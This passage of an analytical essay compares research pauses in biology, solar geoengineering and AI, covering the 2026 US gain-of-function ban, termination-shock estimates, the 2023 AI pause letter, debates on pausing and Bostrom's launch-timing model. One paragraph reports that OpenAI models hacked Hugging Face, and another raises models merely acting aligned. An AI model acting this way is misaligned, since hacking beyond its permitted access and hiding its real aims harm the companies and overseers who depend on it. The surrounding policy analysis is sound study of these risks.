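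The NIH stopped accepting applications for such research almost at once. In June, it said it would end support for projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the others. To decide which projects the order covered, staff at the NIH's infectious-disease institute made a list, then shortened it using their own judgement about which projects were really dangerous. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH calls shortening the list inappropriate and says its deputy director told staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

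The suspensions were much broader than in 2014. Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted more than 40 awards that the NIH suspended, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. The deputy director flagged 172 more. If the NIH suspended all of those too, the total would be about ten times the number in 2014.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Laboratories that study it often look at how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs, which is probably why so many of them fell under a definition that covers resistance. In a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025), 40 organisations protested that the suspensions would make it harder to develop tests and treatments. The suspensions may therefore harm patients, many of them in poor countries.

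The replacement policy came more than ten months after its deadline. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research counts as dangerous if it could have serious consequences for society and it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, such as making a disease agent easier to spread or harder to treat. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, may lose federal funding for up to five years.

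Research that might produce one of these outcomes goes to a single national review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The 2017 panel could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits seemed large enough, but the new body has to make sure that a project will *not* become dangerous gain-of-function research, and the researchers have to submit a plan for preventing that. Under a footnote, officials still weigh the benefits when judging the possible harm to society, so two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether the ban covers a given project.

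Critics of gain-of-function research have got much of what they wanted. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and the policy of making lead researchers responsible for reporting risks. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy is too broad and will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules worry that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

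NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspended projects will stay paused until the review body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which was due by mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed them as paused. Some have been idle for well over a year while officials decide whether the rules apply to them.

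### Why one dispute ended and the other did not

The 1974 pause succeeded partly because the field was small and had one main funder. The eleven signatories knew many of the people they had to persuade, and the NIH could enforce its guidelines by attaching them to grants. The 2014 pause had the same advantages, since it concerned 21 projects and the government paid for all of them. These features help to explain why people complied in both cases, but they can't explain why only the 1974 dispute ended.

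A common funder also has little control over research it does not pay for. The 1976 guidelines did not bind companies, and according to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded research would take a new law. This limit matters more in fields where companies pay for most of the work, as they did in AI when campaigners called for a pause in training in 2023.

The two fields were much more alike than the questions they faced. In the 1970s, biologists feared particular events, such as a virus's DNA infecting an animal from inside a bacterium. They could test for these in mice, in a secure laboratory, and have results within a few years. In the gain-of-function dispute, the feared event is a pandemic, which nobody can test in a trial.

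The available data leave the risk uncertain, and estimates of it differ widely. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, replied that with his own laboratory's precautions, this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than three million times higher than his.

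Waiting for more experience wouldn't help much. If laboratories do this work for *n* laboratory-years without causing a pandemic, we can be 95% confident that the yearly chance for one laboratory is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a chance of one in 10,000, we would need 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, which would take 21 laboratories more than 1,400 years. Research on the separate steps, such as how often workers infect themselves, can narrow the range sooner. But much of the disagreement is about whether an altered virus spreads between people, which nobody can ethically test.

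The two pauses also differed in whether the scientists shared a goal. Berg and his colleagues wanted to do their experiments, as did nearly everyone at Asilomar, so they only had to agree on the conditions. In 2014, one side wanted to resume the research and the other thought that some of the experiments should never happen. More time can help people who share a goal find a way to reach it, but when they disagree about the goal, somebody eventually has to decide. Three years of study did not make the government's decision acceptable to the losing side.

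The biologists of 1974 were lucky as well. The danger they feared turned out to be very small, so nobody can show that their pause prevented any harm. It was still a sensible precaution, since they couldn't have known this in advance and it lasted only seven months. But we can learn little from their success about how the same methods would have worked against a real danger. If the mouse experiments had confirmed the danger, biologists would have faced a much harder decision about whether to continue, with companies already investing in the field.

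The 1974 pause also disrupted little because it came before anybody depended on the research. The same is true of part of the 2026 policy. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. These organisms might be able to evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, so for now the ban interrupts very little work, and no patient is waiting for the results.

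## Cooling the planet to buy time for cutting emissions

Solar geoengineering would gain time by using a technology, whereas both biology pauses gained it by holding one back. It would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely off particles that aircraft would release high in the atmosphere. Volcanic eruptions can have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo threw up about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide, which cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius over the next two years. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, cite engineering estimates of $10–20 billion a year for a full-scale programme, while moving the world off fossil fuels might cost $1 trillion a year or more.

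The cooling would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, much of which would stay in the air for centuries and keep making the oceans more acidic. Many supporters therefore want cooling only as a stopgap while countries cut emissions. According to *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (2012), buying time was the main argument for more research in a 2009 report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Unlike alignment, warming has a known solution, which is to stop emitting greenhouse gases. People would need the time mainly to replace power stations, vehicles and factories, and to agree on who pays.

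### The argument and its conditions

Neuber and Ott (2020), in *The Buying Time Argument within the Solar Radiation Management Discourse*, consider a whole climate plan that includes both cooling and emission cuts, and list what would have to be true of it. In plainer words than theirs, the argument runs:

1. The plan aims at a climate goal worth reaching, such as keeping warming well below 2°C.
2. The plan would reach that goal.
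3. The cooling would end within a foreseeable time.
4. Countries would cut emissions at least as much as they would have without the cooling.
5. No better plan would reach the goal.
6. The plan breaks no general moral rule and comes with fair international governance.
7. Therefore the plan, cooling included, is permissible.

Neuber and Ott treat each condition as necessary and the whole set as sufficient. They test the conditions on a proposal by David Keith, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues to use cooling to slow warming without stopping it. Suppose the planet would otherwise warm by 0.2°C a decade and cooling halves that. The next half-degree then takes 50 years instead of 25, which gives people and ecosystems 25 more years to adapt. The final temperature still depends on emissions, so governments would have as much reason as before to cut them.

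To hold warming to 0.1°C a decade, the cooling would have to last about 40 years if emissions fall fast enough to keep warming below 2°C, 160 years with moderate emissions, and about 800 years with very high emissions. Neuber and Ott think nobody can responsibly plan a programme that runs well past the end of this century, because no government can promise to maintain it for four to six generations. Only the 40-year programme is short enough, and they suspect it would be more or less unnecessary if emissions fell that fast. They would first compare it with restoring forests and peatlands and helping poor countries adapt.

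"Superfluous" seems too strong. Forty years of warming can still kill many people, and Neuber and Ott allow that rejecting the cooling may be hard to justify if countries are cutting emissions fast enough. They are more convincing when they point out that supporters are inconsistent, because supporters say the world needs cooling since governments cut emissions too slowly, but promise the cooling will be temporary since governments will cut them quickly. Some critics are inconsistent in the opposite way. They think governments could manage an extremely rapid and costly energy transition but could not use cooling responsibly.

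Neuber and Ott think fairness requires the consent of every affected country, and they want a moratorium on deployment until a body such as the UN General Assembly agrees. If a plan meets the conditions only in part, they use the danger of human overconfidence as a tiebreaker and would rather not go ahead. But a tiebreaker only works if the other considerations are balanced. The countries that suffer most from warming didn't consent to it either, and someone who expects them to suffer greatly won't think the considerations are balanced.

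### Preparing an option for later generations

Many people who would not cool the planet now still want research on it, so that later generations can choose to. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, calls this the "arm the future" argument. It starts from the claim that cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but that governments have made little progress and probably won't make much soon. People fifty or more years from now may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be bad, but less bad than the catastrophe, and they can choose it only if somebody has done the research. The argument concludes that research should start now.

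The philosopher Gregor Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, analysed the argument without endorsing or rejecting it. He wanted to bring out its assumptions so that readers could tell which objections would undermine it. Betz and Cacean (2012), in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*, reduced the case for research to four main claims, all of which must be true for the argument to succeed: the technology should be ready for use at some future point, research would probably make it ready, nothing else would do this better, and the side effects of research are negligible by comparison.

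Betz and Cacean found a long dispute about whether the technology is desirable, but very little discussion of whether research must start immediately. The second question deserves more attention, given Toby Ord's warning that work done decades ahead is often misdirected.

Gardiner raises three main objections. First, research might weaken efforts to cut emissions and so help cause the emergency it is meant to prepare for. Second, the argument leaves out other ways to help future people, such as a crash programme to develop cheap clean energy, a reserve of solar panels or a plan for resettling refugees. Third, the people preparing for the emergency would be the ones causing it, and people who endanger others through their own failure owe them more than a risky remedy, perhaps including a large compensation fund.

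In a parody, Gardiner imagines a parent arguing that climate change may bring chaos in which the family has to fight to survive, so the parents should take the children out of school and train them for combat. He thinks most people would see this as evading responsibility while there is still time to prevent the chaos.

These objections mostly show that research would not be enough. It could still be worth doing, since a country can pay for both research and solar panels. The parody works largely because combat training would take over the children's lives and threaten the neighbours. The worry about weaker emission cuts is more serious, because even cheap research could be harmful if it led to them.

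Another argument for research applies even to people who don't want the technology used. Betz and Cacean note that research could reveal dangers in time to prevent a hasty deployment. Hartzmark and Shue develop this point, arguing that a country facing deadly heat may decide to cool the planet by itself, and that researchers would have to show it would be worse off to change its mind. Gardiner would reply that big projects tend to get finished once they have started. But Mathur (2026) reports in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* that Harvard's SCoPEx, a project to study reflective particles in the stratosphere, was cancelled.

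### Whether extra time weakens effort

Protection from a risk can make people less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024) describes a test with 2,284 people representative of the US population. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about climate change in general, and a third about an unrelated topic. Participants could then give money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They were also asked whether they supported a carbon tax and planned to reduce their personal emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter.

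In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that average support for cutting emissions did not fall among 2,509 US residents, and it may have risen among those who were initially less supportive. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) ran an experiment in which group members had to cooperate to limit climate damage, and varied how effective and certain geoengineering was. People generally cooperated more on cutting emissions because geoengineering was available.

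The wording matters, however. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, one study did find that support for emission cuts fell when it presented geoengineering as a "great solution" that needed little else.

So a short, honest description probably doesn't make ordinary people give up on cutting emissions. Governments and companies may behave differently. In an online discussion of Antoan and colleagues' result, Olaf Corry objected that elites would decide about geoengineering, and that they could use the research to justify weaker cuts whatever the public thought. MacMartin agreed that opinion polls don't determine policy, but doubted that people would see cooling as a reason to stop cutting emissions, any more than drivers run red lights because they have airbags. Mike MacCracken thought the danger had shrunk because wind and solar power are now so cheap. Informal polls of specialists have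 produced a range of views on whether cooling would slow emission cuts or speed them up, though one of these polls, SRM360's *Emissions survey* in November 2025, had only 29 respondents.

Hartzmark and Shue study incentives rather than attitudes, using an economic model in which governments tax carbon at the rate that is best for overall welfare. If carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million, up from 427 today in the model, the best tax without cooling would be about $121 a tonne. If cooling were certain to continue, it would be about $33, because each extra tonne would do less damage. A lower tax also reduces the reward for inventing a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The risk that cooling stops restores part of this incentive, and overall the expected wait for such an invention grows only from 49 years to 50.

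In this model, cutting emissions less is a sensible response to a smaller danger. Neuber and Ott require that cooling not reduce emission cuts at all, a condition that even an ideal government would break. A looser condition would require only that people end up better off despite the smaller cuts. Under Hartzmark and Shue's main assumptions they do, though the gain is worth only 0.015% of consumption from today's standpoint, and 0.19% once warming reaches 2°C. Real governments often tax carbon too lightly already, so a further fall in effort could do more harm than the model implies.

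### What happens if the cooling stops

The particles would fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide would remain. If countries masked a lot of warming and then stopped, the warming would arrive quickly. SRM360's *What is termination shock?* gives the example of a programme that begins in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5°C. If it ended abruptly after some decades, temperatures would rebound over about ten years. In 2018 Carbon Brief reported an estimate that such warming could be up to four times as fast as climate change, probably too fast for many species. A newer study also includes the cost of damage caused by the speed of warming. The economist Gernot Wagner told Luhn, in *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*, that geoengineering "is riskier than it looks at first glance".

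Parker and Irvine (2018) reply in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that a shock would occur only if the cooling were large, stopped suddenly and did not resume. About half of the resulting warming would come in the first decade after the cooling stopped. So if the world can tolerate an extra 0.2°C in a decade, a programme masking up to 0.4°C could stop overnight without exceeding that limit. Countries could wind down a larger programme gradually, although at 0.2°C a decade this would take 50 years for each degree of cooling.

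An accidental interruption would leave time for repairs. About 92% of the cooling particles would remain after a month, and more than half after eight months, so restarting within a few months would prevent most of the rise in temperature. Spare equipment and widely scattered airfields would protect the programme against attacks and disasters, and no country could end it alone if several were able to run it.

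This is a good answer to the fear of accidents, but less so to the fear that political cooperation will break down over a century or more. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance each year that the cooling stops for good, which they regard as pessimistic. Combining this with the durations that Neuber and Ott discuss gives these figures:

| Emissions | Years of cooling needed | Chance of a permanent stop before the planned end |
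|---|---:|---:|
| Fast cuts | 40 | 18% |
| Moderate | 160 | 55% |
| Very high | 800 | 98% |

Stopping near the beginning or planned end of a programme would do little damage, because the cooling would be weak then. A 40-year programme that halved a warming rate of 0.2°C a decade would never mask more than 0.4°C, which is about the limit for a sudden stop under Parker and Irvine's rule. So the risk is modest if countries use the time to cut emissions. If they don't, they will need more cooling for longer, and stopping will be harder.

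New inventions might not solve this quickly. Hartzmark and Shue consider a future in which carbon dioxide has reached 650 parts per million and people have both cheap clean energy and machines that remove 15 billion tonnes of it a year. Even with no new emissions, it would take about 72 years to return to 512 parts per million, the level at which cooling starts in their model. The chance of getting through those 72 years without cooling stopping permanently is about 70%. Allowing for continued emissions, the chance of a safe exit in the model is 64%, or 47% if neither technology exists yet at 650 parts per million.

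### Research and policy in 2026

Nobody is yet cooling the planet on a scale that affects the climate. Mathur reports that an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide by spring 2025. Keith and MacMartin's scenario for moderate emissions starts with 35,000 tonnes of sulphur a year.

In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme expected warming to pass 1.5°C within a few years, but judged that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response. The same month, Keith said that 25 years of research had found no "showstopper" risks, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He was referring to small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, and he acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance. The UN agency's objections include the lack of a global governance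 system, so part of the disagreement is about whether political institutions can keep a programme within those limits.

Some governments want to prevent deployment or at least detect it. The European Union is offering €35 million for research and coordination on detecting whether someone has started cooling the planet and identifying them. Germany's environment agency has recommended an international agreement not to use the technology, and Mexico has announced measures to prohibit experiments. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seek a strategic advantage from geoengineering while regulation lags. In November, researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The complaint that Asilomar left out the people at risk applies more strongly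 to closed meetings about a technology that could change the weather for everyone.

### Using a technology or withholding one

One country could cool the whole planet on its own. Hartzmark and Shue call this the "free-driver" problem, a term from the economist Martin Weitzman. Buying time this way therefore takes much less agreement than a research pause, which one holdout can defeat. But countries that object may have no peaceful way to stop the cooling.

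A pause mostly delays benefits, but cooling could change rainfall and damage ecosystems, harming people who never agreed to it. Supporters of cooling therefore have to show that the method is safe enough and that the extra time is worth having.

A mistaken pause is usually easier to end than a cooling programme, even if some progress has built up in the meantime. The warming that cooling hides grows for as long as emissions outpace removal, so later generations have to keep the programme going or spend decades phasing it out. The people who start the cooling may die before anyone can safely reverse their decision, which makes a default in favour of buying time much harder to defend in this case.

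## The 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI training

The best-known request to hold AI back is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to start at once, include every major developer and be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

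During the six months, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Researchers would keep working to make existing models safer and easier to understand. Developers would also help lawmakers set up new regulators, track large stocks of compute, make companies liable for harm and find public money for safety research.

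This was a lot to do in six months. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work would take longer. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Both claims are plausible, but a pause long enough to finish the work might also be long enough for rivals to catch up.

The institute compared its plan to Asilomar, but the biologists there shared a goal and, for the most part, a funder. The letter also listed gain-of-function research among technologies society had already paused, although the US government had lifted that pause in 2017.

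### Why people signed

Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it came out, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's leading AI researchers, also signed. The institute's site now shows 31,810 signatures. Pranksters added some false names after the letter leaked.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked 143 early signatories for their reasons and heard from 37. Almost none had expected a six-month pause. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Those who replied may not be typical, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, gave a similar account. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its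 impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

Many supporters therefore treated the letter as publicity rather than a plan. That carries some of the risk habryka described in 2022, that advocates drift away from saying exactly what they believe. The investor and AI entrepreneur Reid Hoffman told Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), that the letter's authors had lost credibility with AI developers, whom they would need to persuade.

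### What followed, and what the letter caused

No pause followed. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, according to The Decoder (2023). *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* records that in May he told the Senate under oath that the company had no plans to start within six months. This probably reflected the company's existing schedule rather than compliance with the letter. Most people in a later debate about the letter thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, OpenAI could have agreed to the pause without delaying anything.

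Company spending rose after the letter, but there is no sign that the letter caused the increase. In September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun, but the success of ChatGPT had already started the race, which is why the institute wrote the letter.

The clearest effect on policy was in Europe. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act published a statement that cited the letter. They shared some of its concerns, though not its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on, and called for a global summit. But they said recent advances in AI had made them reconsider their work, so they might have done much the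 same without the letter.

Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified at the same U.S. Senate hearing as Altman (Fortune, 2023). Altman proposed licences for models above some threshold of compute or capability (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). The letter probably didn't give him the idea of outside oversight, since the letter itself quotes an earlier OpenAI statement in favour of independent review. By September, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and Britain was preparing an international summit. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, thought the commitments were far too weak but had some hope for the summit.

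In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus gives the letter some credit for the increased attention to AI policy but says most other things hadn't changed. That seems fair. The letter made it more respectable to voice fears that ChatGPT would have raised anyway, and it gave some politicians a document to cite, but it gained alignment researchers no measurable time.

### Belrose's case against a pause

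In September 2023, the Center for Effective Altruism's Ben West hosted an online debate about pausing AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised it in *Pause For Thought*, reports that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that any pause governments were likely to adopt would increase the risk of a catastrophe.

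Her first reason was that researchers rarely get a complex system right on the first try. They need to test a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. The letter would have limited this testing to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought researchers could already align fairly well. She regarded the years before 2020 as a natural experiment, because alignment researchers then had no general-purpose models to study and relied on theory. In her view, their work achieved very little and left the field with several misleading ideas.

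This is weak evidence that theory can't work, because the field was tiny then and hardly anyone had tried. The failure of one theoretical approach also doesn't show that the experimental approach will succeed. Several critics told Belrose that training a model to behave well might only teach it to play a pleasant character, without changing its aims.

Later events support parts of both views. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 essay, describes how researchers lost much of their optimism because OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So alignment hadn't kept up as well as Belrose had hoped. But researchers saw this failure only because somebody had built models capable of it.

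A commenter on the essay thought the value of a pause depends on whether methods that align one model also work on the next. If they do, a pause gives researchers more time to develop them on existing models. The commenter expected disaster with or without a pause if the methods don't carry over. The commenter also asked whether several years of experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could have produced methods that would have prevented the hack. Nobody knows, but we would learn a lot from the answer about how useful a pause at GPT-4o's level would have been.

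### Why progress may jump when a pause ends

How powerful a model a company can train depends on its budget, how much computation each dollar buys, and how efficiently its training methods use that computation. All three can still improve during a ban on large training runs. Manufacturers keep making better chips, which people also buy for video games and scientific work. Researchers keep finding better training methods, which they can test on small models. When the ban ends, companies can apply all these gains to their next model at once.

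Belrose estimated that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. If, for illustration, the efficiency of training methods also doubled every year and budgets stayed the same, the most powerful training run a company could afford would grow by a factor of about 2.6 each year. After a six-month pause, the next run could be about 1.6 times as powerful as the last. After a five-year pause, it could be 128 times as powerful, and researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

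In this simple example, the pause delays AGI only if it is still in force when AGI becomes possible. Five years after the pause began, companies can train the same model they could have trained without it. A year's delay would still give every researcher an extra year, but a year's pause produces a year's delay only if it also stops the gains from building up.

If a six-month pause halved the rate at which training methods improved, it would delay later models by about two months. That would give about 350 researchers, roughly the size of the technical field in 2023, some 60 more researcher-years, compared with 175 for a true six-month delay. They would also get less time with the more powerful models, and Larsen and colleagues considered that time the most valuable.

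The jump might be smaller than this because companies learn from each large model how to build the next one, and a pause would interrupt that learning. Bigger clusters of chips also take time to build and are hard to run, so companies might need years to use everything that had built up. Regulators could raise the limit in stages, although Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this carefully. For a six-month pause, both the jump and the benefit would probably be modest.

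Alexander describes a "surgical" pause that avoids some of these problems. The leading developers would wait until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals needed to catch up. With a two-year lead, they could pause for almost two years and study the most informative models available. But they might not recognise the right moment or might overestimate their lead. On this view, March 2023 was too early, and an early pause that seemed pointless could have made people less willing to pause later.

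### Where the work would go

Belrose also expected a pause to move AI development to places where developers were less careful. Researchers who cared least about safety could join companies in countries that had not paused, or work for them remotely. Illegal projects could rent computers abroad. The companies most worried about safety would be the most likely to obey, so even a pause within one country could favour their more reckless competitors.

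*Misaligned Incentives* develops this objection through a conversation between its author, who had favoured a pause, and antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. A secret AI can be useful every day, whereas a secret nuclear weapon gains a country little until others know that it exists. So antra expects people to start breaking any limit on training within three or four years. Companies now compete mainly by building larger data centres, which discourages smaller rivals from trying. If a pause capped the size of training runs, antra argues, the way to win would be to find more efficient methods, and many talented people would start looking for them.

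Critics in the comments replied that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts. They also doubted that a pause would lead to much more research on efficiency, because companies already do such research when it is profitable. antra answered that useful work on new designs needs far less power and that people could conceal it. If antra is right, a pause would have to cover much smaller computers and become stricter each year as methods improved. The essay's author became more wary of a pause, but wanted experts to draft rules in advance, possibly including a pause, for governments to adopt after a serious incident.

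A pause could also change which companies are in the industry afterwards, and the new ones might be more or less careful than today's. In an exchange about *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht accepted that the purpose of a pause is to buy time, but doubted that the industry's present companies and finances would survive one.

### Lifting a pause, or slowing down instead

One reply to Belrose is that a pause is reversible. If researchers find they can't make progress without stronger models, governments can let companies build them. This is a good reply if officials are willing to act on such evidence, but antra thinks politics would make it nearly impossible to lift a pause, and that people who expected this would have more reason to cheat. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett gave examples of temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. The 2014 pause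 on virus research did end, but two years later than the government had planned.

Others would rather slow AI development than stop it. Under a 2026 proposal, AI would take five to ten years to make as much progress as it made in 2025. Researchers could study each new generation of models for longer, and nobody would have to choose the right moment to stop or restart. Workers would have more time to retrain, and governments would have more time to support people who lost their jobs.

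Supporters of a pause answer that the right speed is also hard to choose, and that officials can enforce a complete stop more easily than a slowdown. They add that a pause can turn into a slowdown whenever researchers need a more powerful model. Another suggestion is to advance in steps, stopping after each one until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most powerful existing systems.

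A slowdown avoids the jump only while it lasts. In the earlier example, suppose regulators allow training runs to grow at a fifth of the usual pace, while chips and methods improve as before. If the rules ended after five years, companies could afford a training run almost 50 times as powerful as the largest one previously allowed, compared with 128 times after a complete pause. A slowdown that included chip-making and research on training methods would reduce this danger, but it would be much harder to enforce.

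### Karnofsky's ideal pause and the ones on offer

Belrose opposed even an effective global pause. She put the chance of a catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%, and the chance that such a pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%. If both figures are right, the pause would do far more harm than good, even if it removed all the risk from misaligned AI. Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly, because the usual problem with treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work.

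Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a much higher estimate in 2023. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at 10% to 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky wrote that the world would have paused if everyone had shared his views. His ideal pause covered large training runs, the chips for them, and improvements in training methods, so it would have prevented most of the jump. Developers would resume when they could go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again before the risk rose. He thought this might take decades. Unlike Belrose, he believed researchers could still learn a huge amount from existing models.

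He was much less sure about partial pauses. He thought it would probably be good if the US Congress banned training runs above the current level until scientists could show that the risks were limited, provided the ban had broad public support. He supported this even if other countries hadn't agreed and the ban didn't cover chips, because it would show the world how seriously America took the danger. But he expected harm from a badly enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement. In the meantime, he favoured policies in which companies commit to pausing if their models reach certain danger levels and their safeguards aren't ready.

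### A prohibition without an end date

The institute's 2025 statement dropped the fixed period. On 22 October, more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's site now lists 134,015 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition: scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public must strongly support developing it. In a US poll that the institute released at the same time, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree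 that it is safe and controllable.

The 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models immediately, while the 2025 statement would interrupt little of companies' present work because it lets them build anything short of superintelligence. But developers may not know in advance that a training run will produce superintelligence, so governments would have to set the limit well below that level, as proposals for international agreements try to do.

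A six-month pause ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. The prohibition proposed in 2025 would last until developers convince others that it is safe to proceed, which makes delay the default. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 proposal, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The disadvantage is that the prohibition might never end. The statement doesn't specify who decides when a consensus exists, and researchers already hold confident but very different views about alignment. Alexander, writing two years earlier, thought a world that never built advanced AI would be in danger too. He estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and a more than 50% chance that a world without AI would suffer catastrophe or severe decline within a century. If he is right, short pauses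 could be very useful but a permanent one would be dangerous.

The second condition lets the public veto even a superintelligence that scientists believe is safe. Asilomar's organisers gave the public no such power over recombinant DNA. But the statement doesn't specify which public, and opinions about AI differ widely between countries. If Americans refused and the Chinese agreed, the signatories would have to decide whether the condition had been met.

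## Nick Bostrom's calculation of how long to delay superintelligence

People who want to delay superintelligence seldom calculate how long the delay should last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the best delay for people alive now. His models often favour launching soon, which surprised many readers because he has spent much of his career warning that AI could cause human extinction.

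About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people who die during a delay may lose centuries of life. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

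Bostrom bases his calculation on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and he leaves a calculation from the impersonal view for future work.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never builds it. People have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, for the rest of their lives. At that rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years.

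If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is less than about 97%.

The threshold is this high because the assumed benefit is huge and everyone receives it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the threshold would be 33%. If it gave one person in 100 the full 1,400 years and the rest no extra years, life expectancy would rise only to about 54 years, and the threshold would be about 25%.

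The 97% figure is the risk at which average life expectancy stops rising. It doesn't follow that anyone should accept a risk that high. Bostrom points out that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

### Launching when the risk is falling

The choice changes if safety research makes a later launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds about 70 years to each person's life expectancy (5% of 1,400). But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an expected 700 years, which subtracts about 18 years, so waiting is clearly better.

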